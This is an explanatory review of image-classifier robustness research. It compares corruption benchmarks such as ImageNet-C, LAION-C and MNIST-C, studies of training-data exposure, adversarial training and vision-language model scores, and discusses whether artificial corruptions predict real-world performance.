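| Distortion | Before | After | After, severity 5 only |
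|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

Most of the benchmark is clearly solvable. At the highest severity of vertical lines, training raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the pictures still held the information and the model had not learned to use it. With the strongest stickers, the model was right only 14.3% of the time even after training on stickers, and there may be little left to recognise.

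The gains for shapes and stickers are uncertain because the paper gives two sets of starting figures. Its summary has 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but its per-severity results average 12.3% and 45.4%. The paper also calls the fine-tuned accuracy an upper bound for normal models, yet the CLIP ViT-L in the earlier table reached 98.6% on the checkerboard without that fine-tuning.

For vertical lines, this experiment gives better evidence of novelty than difficulty or FID does. A gain of 42 points from training on them suggests that the model had little such training before. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-C would provide a useful comparison. If a web-trained model gained almost nothing from extra training on blur, it had probably already learned what it could about blur.

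LAION-C's distortions may not stay unfamiliar for long, since the code and images are now on the web. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the distortions to evaluate test-time adaptation, but its images aren't identical to the published ones because it draws its mosaic tiles and stickers from 5,000 photographs instead of the full validation set of 50,000.

### Retraining without the familiar pictures

A more direct way to measure how much exposure matters is to retrain without it. Two experiments did this with CLIP and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both studied drawings and paintings, which are common on the web and rare in ImageNet, and neither tested corruptions.

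In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues started with about 201 million pictures from a deduplicated version of LAION and the ImageNet training set. Their main test was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. For each drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that resembled the drawing more closely. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a training set no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet's is.

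CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training data explain a small part of CLIP's success and that the rest comes from other factors, such as the size and variety of the collection.

A sketch of a cat stays in the training set after pruning if no drawing in the test set resembles it, and the model can still learn from it how to recognize sketched objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned collection, about 11 million pictures, still consisted of drawings, paintings and other "renditions".

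This time they removed the whole category. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only the pictures it was very sure were photographs. They then trained CLIP on these 57 million photographs and compared it with CLIP models trained on other sets of the same size:

| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
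|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The loss was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Extra photographs did help a little, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

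The later result is more relevant to ImageNet-C, because a web collection contains whole categories of corrupted images but hardly any copies of the benchmark's own. Deleting the near matches to ImageNet-C's noisy photographs would leave millions of other noisy photographs. Deleting all corrupted photographs would be harder than deleting drawings, since blur and noise come in every degree and almost every photograph on the web has some JPEG compression. It might also have a smaller effect, because mild blur removes only fine detail, while a drawing changes outline, texture and colour.

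### Training on generated pictures

Training on generated images is another way to reduce exposure to corruption, if those images contain less noise and compression damage than real photographs. Singh and colleagues' 2024 comparison included several models trained on generated images, and all of them kept a smaller share of their accuracy under corruption than similar models trained on real images.

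Most of the models trained on generated pictures were also less accurate on clean images, which makes retention hard to compare. One pair of CLIP models avoids this problem because both had a clean accuracy of 55%. One was trained on 64 million real pictures and the other on 371 million generated ones. Singh and colleagues found that on ImageNet-C corruptions the model trained on real pictures kept 44% of its accuracy, while the one trained on generated pictures kept only 31% despite its larger training set. A third model, trained on a mixture of 371 million real and generated pictures, kept 52%, as much as one trained on 371 million real pictures. This fits the idea that a model needs only some examples of damage.

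Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to models seeing common corruptions in real photographs that generated pictures lack. However, they did not count the corruptions in either kind of data, and some of their results fit the explanation badly. SynCLR learned from 600 million generated pictures and MoCo v3 from ImageNet's photographs, both without labels. Each then received a final layer trained on ImageNet.

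| | SynCLR (generated) | MoCo v3 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| Five ImageNet-C corruptions | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Five depth-based corruptions from ImageNet-3DCC | 59.4% | 58.1% |
| Motion blur, ImageNet-C version | 37.5% | 48.7% |
| Motion blur, camera moving sideways, ImageNet-3DCC version | 54.8% | 54.4% |

SynCLR is ten points behind on the ImageNet-C corruptions and slightly ahead on the depth-based ones. Image generators may imitate fog and soft backgrounds but not grain or compression, which could explain part of this difference. But a lack of motion blur in the training data can't explain why SynCLR is far behind on one set's version of motion blur and level on the other's. Generated pictures also differ from photographs in other ways, such as faint artefacts in their fine detail, and these may matter as much as the missing corruptions.

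### Scores of the models of 2026

Many of the leading models of 2026 are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers mostly test them with questions about an image, so their scores can't be compared directly with those on ImageNet-C or LAION-C.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It applies 49 kinds of change to the pictures and covers nine open-weight models in its main comparison, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. With clean pictures, the models correctly answered 85% to 91% of a sample of 869 questions from MMBench, a general test. Most of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by a point or less, and even severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points on average. Artefacts from enlarging the picture and elastic distortion were the most harmful, with losses of up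 to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down reduced accuracy by 10.3 points.

This looks like the effect of exposure, since the web has many dark and compressed photographs but few warped ones. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is instead how the models cut a picture into patches, which stretching or resampling disturbs more than a change in brightness does. Enlarged pictures are not rare on the web, which favours their explanation for that case. Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, sometimes more than severe glass blur did, so the "mild" setting may not be mild for a model.

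Question tests have a complication that ordinary classification doesn't. A model can often answer correctly without looking, from the wording alone. Saxena and colleagues therefore also run each test with no picture and calculate

share of the visual benefit lost = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without a picture).

Having the picture raised MMBench scores by 46.7 points on average, so a six-point drop would be 13% of the benefit. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, it raised scores by only 11.9 points, so the same drop would be about half the benefit. A small loss on MMMU-Pro is therefore weak evidence of robust vision. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 answered 62.9% of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly with clean pictures and 63.2% with moderate noise (σ = 0.10).

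In October, *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten hosted models on computer-drawn diagrams with added grain. The strongest grain was between severities 2 and 3 in ImageNet-C. Five of the ten models are shown here.

| Model | Clean diagrams | Strongest grain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% | −6.1 |
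| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.4% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% | −1.1 |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 34.4% | −4.3 |

None of the ten lost more than Claude Opus 5. These losses are larger than they look, because the paper's adjusted scores imply that always giving the most common answer to each type of question would earn about 37%. Claude Opus 5 was only about 25 points above that, so it lost roughly a quarter of its advantage. Grain also obscures bold lines in a diagram less than it would obscure the texture of fur.

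Tasks that depend on fine detail show larger effects. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models to name the font in a picture of text. Gemini-3-Flash was best on clean pictures at 66.7%, but blur lowered its score by 17.3 points to 49.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under every condition. Blur therefore only brought the better model down to the weaker one's level, though the paper calls this a trade-off between capability and fragility. GPT-5.2 improved from 53.5% to 61.8% with light JPEG compression, possibly because compression smoothed away distracting detail.

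Many models still lose much of their accuracy on heavily damaged images, and they are poor at predicting the loss. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 27 open and six proprietary models to predict how much accuracy they would lose. Strong blur and occlusion reduced most of the open models to guessing on multiple-choice questions. A simple forecast, the average loss of the other open models, beat the open models' own predictions by 15 points on average over four kinds of damage. It beat the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only two and three points, respectively.

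Outsiders can't check how much blur or noise was in the commercial models' training images, because they can't search those images. Molmo2's developers released data as well as the model, but a search of that data might still miss some corrupted images, because developers often build such models around an image network that someone else trained earlier on other images.

### Does exposure spoil the test?

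*LAION-C* argues that if a model has trained on millions of blurred pictures, testing it on blur doesn't show how it would handle something unexpected. The test therefore needs kinds of damage the model hasn't seen, even if they are highly artificial.

Someone who builds a driver-assistance camera may not care whether the model learned to handle snow from pictures of snow, as long as the camera works in snow. Blur, noise and compression are common on the web because they are common in photography, so learning from web images is a sensible way to prepare for them. For this builder, LAION-C is the less realistic test, because cameras don't cover their pictures with stars and circles.

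The second view is right when someone is choosing a model to use under known conditions, because an ImageNet-C score is useful there however the model achieved it, as long as the corruptions resemble the expected ones. The first view is right when a researcher claims that a new network design or training method generalises better. Comparing a web-trained CLIP with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 can't support such a claim, since the two differ in their exposure to corrupted images as well as in design. Training both on the same pictures would at least make their exposure equal.

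Unfamiliar distortions are also the better choice for anyone worried about unforeseen faults. This assumes that a model that can handle mosaics and stickers will also handle other unexpected problems. *LAION-C* calls its benchmark a proxy for unseen challenges, but doesn't test whether scores on it predict how well models handle them.

Training on the test photographs themselves is harmful under either view, but a web collection can contain fewer of them than ImageNet's own training set does. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for copies of the ImageNet validation images, allowing for small shifts and crops. They found copies of 0.14% of these images in LAION-400M and of 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. ImageNet-C is made from the same 50,000 validation images, so the larger share is about 1,300 photographs, few enough for an experimenter to leave out of the test.

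## What do results on MNIST and other simple datasets show?

Anyone can inspect MNIST's training images, unlike those of commercial models, so researchers who train a network on them can know which corruptions the training data lacks. Training is also quick, so researchers still try out new methods on MNIST first. However, digits are much simpler than photographs, and results on MNIST don't always hold for photographs.

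### Fifteen corruptions out of 31

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits. It adapts seven from ImageNet-C: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. Four more shift, rotate, shear or rescale the digit. The last four are "stripe", which inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle; "zigzag" and "dotted line", which draw bright lines across the image; and "Canny edges", which replaces the digit with its outlines.

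Mu and Gilmer trained networks on many combinations of 31 candidate corruptions and found which ones caused much the same failures. They then chose 15 that together covered a wide range. Each also had to lower the accuracy of several models, leave the digit recognisable and be something a model could plausibly encounter in use.

Each corruption has one strength instead of five. Mu and Gilmer set it high enough to reduce the accuracy of convolutional networks but low enough to keep the digit legible, which they judged by looking at the images. They write that networks remain far below human performance but give no human score. Their criterion of realism is also loose, since they include a corruption that leaves only the digit's outlines, which few cameras or pens would produce.

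### Six networks on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer tested a plain convolutional network, Conv1, and five networks from earlier research on adversarial attacks. Conv2 and one version of Conv3 were trained on digits altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the network's error. The other version of Conv3 was trained against a second network that generates attacks (GAN). The fourth network, a capsule network, represents a digit with small groups of numbers rather than single numbers. The fifth, ABS, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, learns a model of how each digit typically looks and uses the ten models to classify an image.

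The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row, where lower is better.

| Test digits | Conv1, plain | Conv2, PGD | Conv3, PGD | Conv3, GAN | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Translation | 56.3 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 50.2 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
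| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| Zigzag | 91.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.5 |
| Rotation | 93.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
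| Shear | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Spatter | 97.8 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 95.2 |
| Dotted line | 98.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| Mean of the 15 corruptions | 90.7 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 449 | 579 | 497 | 531 | 234 |

Mu and Gilmer report that the plain network's accuracy falls from 99.22% on clean digits to a mean of 91.21% on MNIST-C. That mean includes the clean test set as a sixteenth entry. The mean over the 15 corruptions alone is 90.68%, and the table uses the 15-corruption mean for every network. The difference is only half a point, but a researcher who leaves out the clean digits would seem to have a slightly worse network when comparing it with the published 91.21%.

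At 90.68% accuracy, the plain network makes about twelve times as many errors on corrupted digits as on clean ones. Translation and Canny edges cause 55% of these errors, and the network's mean accuracy on the other 13 corruptions is 95.1%.

Translation causes the most errors, even though it only moves the digit. The makers of MNIST centred every digit, so a network trained only on their pictures gets no examples of digits near the edge. Most training on photographs includes random crops, which provide such examples. The lack of this routine step may therefore account for nearly a third of the plain network's errors on MNIST-C.

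The plain network has the highest mean accuracy of the six, ahead of the capsule network and ABS, and the three adversarially trained networks make 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as it does. Mu and Gilmer picked corruptions that ordinary convolutional networks handle poorly, which should have put the plain network at a disadvantage, so their selection procedure can't easily explain this result.

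### A ratio with a small denominator

Corruption lowers Conv2's accuracy by 19.6 points on average and the plain network's by 8.5, so Conv2 loses 2.3 times as much. Conv2's relative mCE of 449 makes its loss look four and a half times as large as the plain network's.

Relative mCE averages the ratios for the separate corruptions, and most of the discrepancy comes from brightness. Here the baseline is the plain network:

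| Corruption | Conv2's loss | Plain network's loss | Ratio | Points added to relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 53.8 | 1.9 | 28.3 | 189 |
| Impulse noise | 40.9 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 68 |
| Translation | 44.7 | 42.9 | 1.04 | 7 |
| Canny edges | 18.6 | 32.1 | 0.58 | 4 |

Conv2 loses 54 points on brightness and 45 on translation, but brightness adds 27 times as much to its relative mCE as translation does. If the plain network had lost one more point on brightness, Conv2's relative mCE would have been about 384 instead of 449. On ImageNet-C, the baseline loses 13 points on brightness, so a one-point change there would change the score much less.

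Conv3 trained against the GAN is more accurate on corrupted digits than Conv2 (80.0% versus 78.8%), but its relative mCE is worse, mainly because it does worse on brightness.

### Why adversarial training backfires on digits

Mu and Gilmer's explanation for the poor results of adversarial training begins with MNIST's pixel values, which cluster near 0 (black) and 1 (white), as a histogram in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows. A network can therefore set every value below 0.5 to 0 and every value above it to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. This threshold also removes any change to a pixel smaller than about 0.5.

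The usual attack on MNIST may change each pixel by up to 0.3, so the threshold defeats it completely. It fails, however, when a corruption raises the whole background. Suppose brightness adds 0.6 to every pixel:

| Picture | Background | Stroke | Background after the threshold | Stroke after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst attack within the limit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
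| Brightness raised by 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the digit has vanished into a white square. Without the threshold, the stroke would still be 0.4 brighter than its background, which is more than enough contrast for an ordinary network.

Two other papers support parts of this account. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites experimental evidence that networks learn such threshold filters during adversarial training on MNIST. It also reports that a network with a built-in threshold layer reached good adversarial robustness with far fewer training images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* reports the opposite mistake. After digits were altered until people read them as different ones, a threshold model still confidently gave the original label, because both versions were identical after thresholding.

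The threshold explains the results for brightness and fog well. On brightened digits, Conv3 trained against PGD scores 10.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Brightness and fog account for 45% of the gap between Conv2 and the plain network. Half of the gap comes from impulse noise, stripes and zigzags, which change pixels by far more than 0.3. A threshold gives no protection against changes that large, but it's less clear why a network with a threshold does so much worse than one without.

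The threshold explanation is probably incomplete. The capsule network scores below 20% on both brightness and fog, even though Mu and Gilmer don't count it among the adversarially trained models. They took the explanation from earlier work and ran no experiment to isolate the effect of thresholds in their own networks.

### The same training on photographs

Pixel values in a colour photograph spread over the whole range, and the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 may separate a cat's ear from the wall behind it. A threshold would destroy that information, so adversarial training has to produce a different defence.

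Ding, Lui and colleagues, in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how much the spread of pixel values affects robustness to adversarial attacks. They smoothed MNIST digits to give the pixels more intermediate greys, and pushed CIFAR-10's colour values towards the extremes. They then trained and tested new networks on each altered dataset. Clean accuracy barely changed until the alterations became very strong. Accuracy under attack fell significantly on the smoothed digits and rose from 43.2% to 79.7% on the saturated CIFAR-10 images. Near-binary pixels thus make an attack of limited size much easier to resist. Ding and colleagues did not test corruptions, so their experiment supports the first half of the threshold explanation but not the part about brightness and fog.

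On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training does help, though less than Mu and Gilmer imply when they call the improvement dramatic. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18 networks in several ways and tested them on 18 corruption types:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 74.6% |
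| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| PixMix | 94.1% | 88.3% |

Adversarial training raises accuracy on corrupted photographs by one point but lowers it on clean ones by more than ten. The result looks better when measured by retention, the share of clean accuracy that the network keeps on corrupted images, which rises from 79% to 90%. On CIFAR-100-C, the same training lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 47.3%.

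### Training on 30 corruptions and testing on the next

Mu and Gilmer also used their 31 corruptions to test whether training a network on many corruptions helps it handle one it wasn't trained on. They trained Conv1 on clean digits, continued training it on all the corruptions except one, and tested it on the one left out. For comparison, in separate runs they continued the training on all 31 corruptions or on only the tested corruption.

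| Test corruption | Clean digits only | The other 30 | All 31 | This one only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Canny edges | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Scaling | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Mean of the 15 in MNIST-C | 90.7% | 92.2% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
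| Mean without translation | 93.1% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 99.1% |

Training on the other corruptions raised mean accuracy by only 1.5 points. In their text, Mu and Gilmer report a similar gain, from 90.4% to 91.7%, which may be an average over all 31 corruptions. They conclude that generalising to new corruptions remains hard even after extensive data augmentation.

The average change was small, but accuracy changed substantially on some corruptions. It rose on nine of the 15 corruptions and fell on six. Accuracy rose 31 points on translation but fell 16 points on stripe and almost 11 on scaling. Excluding translation, mean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

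Translation may have improved because some of the 30 training corruptions, such as rotation and shear, also move strokes. The loss on stripes could come from another training corruption, which inverts the whole picture. A network that learns to read white digits on black and black digits on white may fail when one picture contains both. Mu and Gilmer didn't test either idea, but the results fit a later finding by Mintun and colleagues that training on a few closely related image edits matters more than training on many unrelated ones.

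Models trained on the same corruption they were tested on reached accuracy above 98.5% in every case. The corrupted digits therefore still contained enough information to identify nearly all of them, which is better evidence that they were legible than inspecting them by eye.

### MNIST-C in 2026

Researchers still use Mu and Gilmer's corruptions, sometimes for purposes other than ranking classifiers. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, had four networks vote on corrupted digits to produce realistic labelling mistakes. They also varied the severity, which the original test doesn't do. As the severity increases in their examples, impulse noise closes the gaps in a 5 until it looks like an 8, and shot noise thickens the strokes of a 4 until it could pass for a 9, so a classifier that answers "8" or "9" at that point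 isn't clearly wrong.

Islam and colleagues also applied a brightness corruption to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It hardly changed how often the voters chose each CIFAR-10 class, but on MNIST it shifted many of their answers to a few digits, especially 8. So a corruption that is harmful on one dataset can be harmless on another, even for voters that include ordinary networks.

A test called MNIST-C may not use Mu and Gilmer's corruptions. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) uses the name for MNIST digits with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severities. That version leaves out translation, stripes and Canny edges, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table of six networks.

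Zhang's method, RECAP, passes each digit through a fixed random network and compares the pattern of activity with a stored template for each class. Its relative mCE is 34.1, against 99.9 for a ResNet-18. But RECAP mislabels 11.7% of clean digits and the ResNet-18 only 0.9%, a trade-off Zhang acknowledges. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error by d percentage points, and raises each network's error by its average fraction of that. RECAP's error is then 11.7 + 0.341d and the ResNet-18's is 0.9 + 0.999d. RECAP makes fewer mistakes only if d is more than about 16, so under milder corruption the ResNet-18 is more accurate despite having about three times the relative mCE.

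#### Tamil characters

In *uTHCD-C* (October 2026), Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash applied the idea to a harder handwriting dataset, with 90,950 images of 156 Tamil characters by 753 writers. They used ten corruptions, including one that thins the pen strokes, each at five severities. They fine-tuned nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, using Tamil characters without noise or blur. The table shows five of these networks. Its noise has a standard deviation of 30 on the 0–255 scale, which is the middle severity.

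| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Reduced contrast, mean of five severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% | 61.5% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% | 96.8% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% | 79.4% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% | 81.1% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% | 80.9% |

The five networks' scores on clean characters differ by less than one percentage point. With noise, ConvNeXt's score doesn't drop, while MnasNet's falls to that of random guessing among 156 classes. MnasNet and ShuffleNet are both very small, but size can't fully explain their results under noise, because SqueezeNet, which is smaller than MnasNet, scored 94.9% under the same noise.

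ConvNeXt is the worst of all nine networks on contrast but still has the best mCE, 0.75 against EfficientNet's 0.91, on a scale where the reference network scores 1. Averaging the published accuracies over all ten corruptions puts the two almost level, at 68.8% and 68.6%. ConvNeXt does better on mCE because the metric divides each network's error by the reference network's, which is low on Gaussian noise. ConvNeXt's 26-point lead there therefore affects mCE more than EfficientNet's 35-point lead on contrast.

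### What carries over to other images

MNIST-C shows that adversarial training does not always make image classifiers robust to corruption. The corrupted digits are still legible, and a normally trained network classifies most of them correctly, but three adversarially trained networks do much worse. The counterexample is valid even though the dataset is simple, because a general claim about image classifiers has to hold for simple images too.

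A method that fails on MNIST may still help on photographs. Adversarial training, for example, improves results on CIFAR-10-C by a point, so a developer who rejects every method that fails on MNIST could discard something useful. A failure is also hard to interpret without knowing its cause. The plain network's trouble with translation may disappear if the training images are randomly shifted, whereas a learned threshold is a flaw in how a network resists attacks.

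Success on MNIST supports much weaker conclusions, because the digits lack most of what makes photographs difficult. Each digit is near the centre, so the network doesn't have to locate it. The background is black, so there is no scenery to confuse with the object or to use as a shortcut. The black background also makes some tests easier. For example, deleting random pixels mostly affects pixels that were already black. The images have no colour, so changing the saturation has no effect, and they have no fine texture, such as fur, for blur to remove.

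Results can differ even between small greyscale datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on heavily corrupted Fashion-MNIST images and tested them on clean ones, accuracy was roughly 70–80%, about ten points lower than in the same experiment with digits.

Spratling's results show how poorly a ranking of training methods can carry over. His networks reject an image when their confidence falls below a cutoff, which is set so that they accept 95% of the clean images they classify correctly. The score is the share of corrupted images that a network either classifies correctly and accepts or misclassifies and rejects.

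| Training | MNIST-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.6% | 84.9% | 70.9% | 58.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 75.6% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 52.3% |
| PixMix | 75.3% | 85.4% | 75.2% | 66.0% |
| RegMixup | 60.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% | 58.7% |

Adversarial training ranks first on MNIST but last on all three sets of photographs. RegMixup ranks last on MNIST but beats ordinary training on both CIFAR sets. PixMix is the only method that does well on all four datasets. Spratling used a much smaller network for MNIST than for the photographs, so the comparison isn't perfect.

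Spratling's MNIST results also seem to contradict those of Mu and Gilmer, whose adversarially trained networks did worse than the plain one, but the two scores measure different things. Spratling's score counts a correct answer as a failure if it is rejected for low confidence, so a plain network that classified foggy digits correctly but with low confidence would lose many points. His networks and training settings were different too.

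An explanation developed on a simple dataset can carry over to other data, but it has to be tested there. The threshold account implies that adversarial training should cause problems on any images whose pixels are nearly black or white, such as scanned text, and that brightness and fog corruptions should reveal these problems. The Tamil benchmark would suit such a test, but its ten corruptions don't include brightness or fog, and none of its nine networks had adversarial training. Preethi and colleagues also caution that results on their artificial corruptions don't show how well the networks would read naturally degraded documents.

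## Do artificial corruptions predict how a classifier performs in real conditions?

The caution about the Tamil benchmark also applies to ImageNet-C. Its fog and snow are computer-generated, so a good score may not mean good performance in real weather.

A corruption test could predict real performance in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. It could predict the ranking of models, so that the best model in the test is also the best in use. It could predict the size of the loss, so that a 20-point drop in the test means a drop of about 20 points in use. Or it could predict the kind of failure, such as errors on poorly lit images but not on blurred ones.

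Most studies have tested whether artificial corruptions rank models in the same order as real conditions do. Their results suggest that the rankings match fairly well for some kinds of real damage and poorly for others. Artificial corruptions are much worse at predicting how much accuracy a model will lose.

### New photographs without added damage

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that developers had tried to make robust, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Some of the conditions were artificial, including 38 kinds of corruption and several adversarial attacks. Others used only unmodified images:

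- ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs that reproduces the ImageNet test set
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes
- frames from two collections of videos
- ImageNet-A, made up of photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled

Taori and colleagues measured the other models' effective robustness, which is how far each was above or below the trend line of the 78 ordinary models. Across these other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with that on corruptions and −0.05 with that on adversarial attacks. By contrast, clean accuracy predicted the ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

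Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to artificial shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones. This is evidence against using corruption scores to rank models, but it doesn't show that artificial fog is a poor guide to real fog. Nobody chose the ImageNetV2 photographs for fog, blur or noise, so a model that handles these well had little chance to benefit. There was also little extra robustness to predict, since even the main outliers among models more accurate than a ResNet-50 were only one or two percentage points above the accuracy expected from their results on clean images. Chance variation can easily hide differences that small.

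A corruption that helps predict accuracy on the new datasets doesn't necessarily help when used in training. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better single predictors, but models trained with either one had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

#### The exception for larger datasets

The main models above the line were trained on far more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. But more data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below the line.

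Taori and colleagues studied the effect of dataset size alone by training networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and on fewer of its classes. This changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter more than the number of images. A larger collection may also contain more images like those in the test, as web collections do when the test consists of drawings.

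Adversarial training helped in one natural test, which scored each model on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours in a video. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because adversarial training had lowered their overall accuracy.

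### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared artificial blur with real blur. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table compares error rates on these photographs with average error rates on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. All the rows except the last are for a ResNet-50.

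| Network | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Images repainted in other styles | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on ten times as much data | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58% | 54.3% |

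The networks rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 when a tenth network from the same experiment is included. Every method that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, and adversarial training increased errors on both. This is good evidence that an artificial blur test can predict how models rank on real blur.

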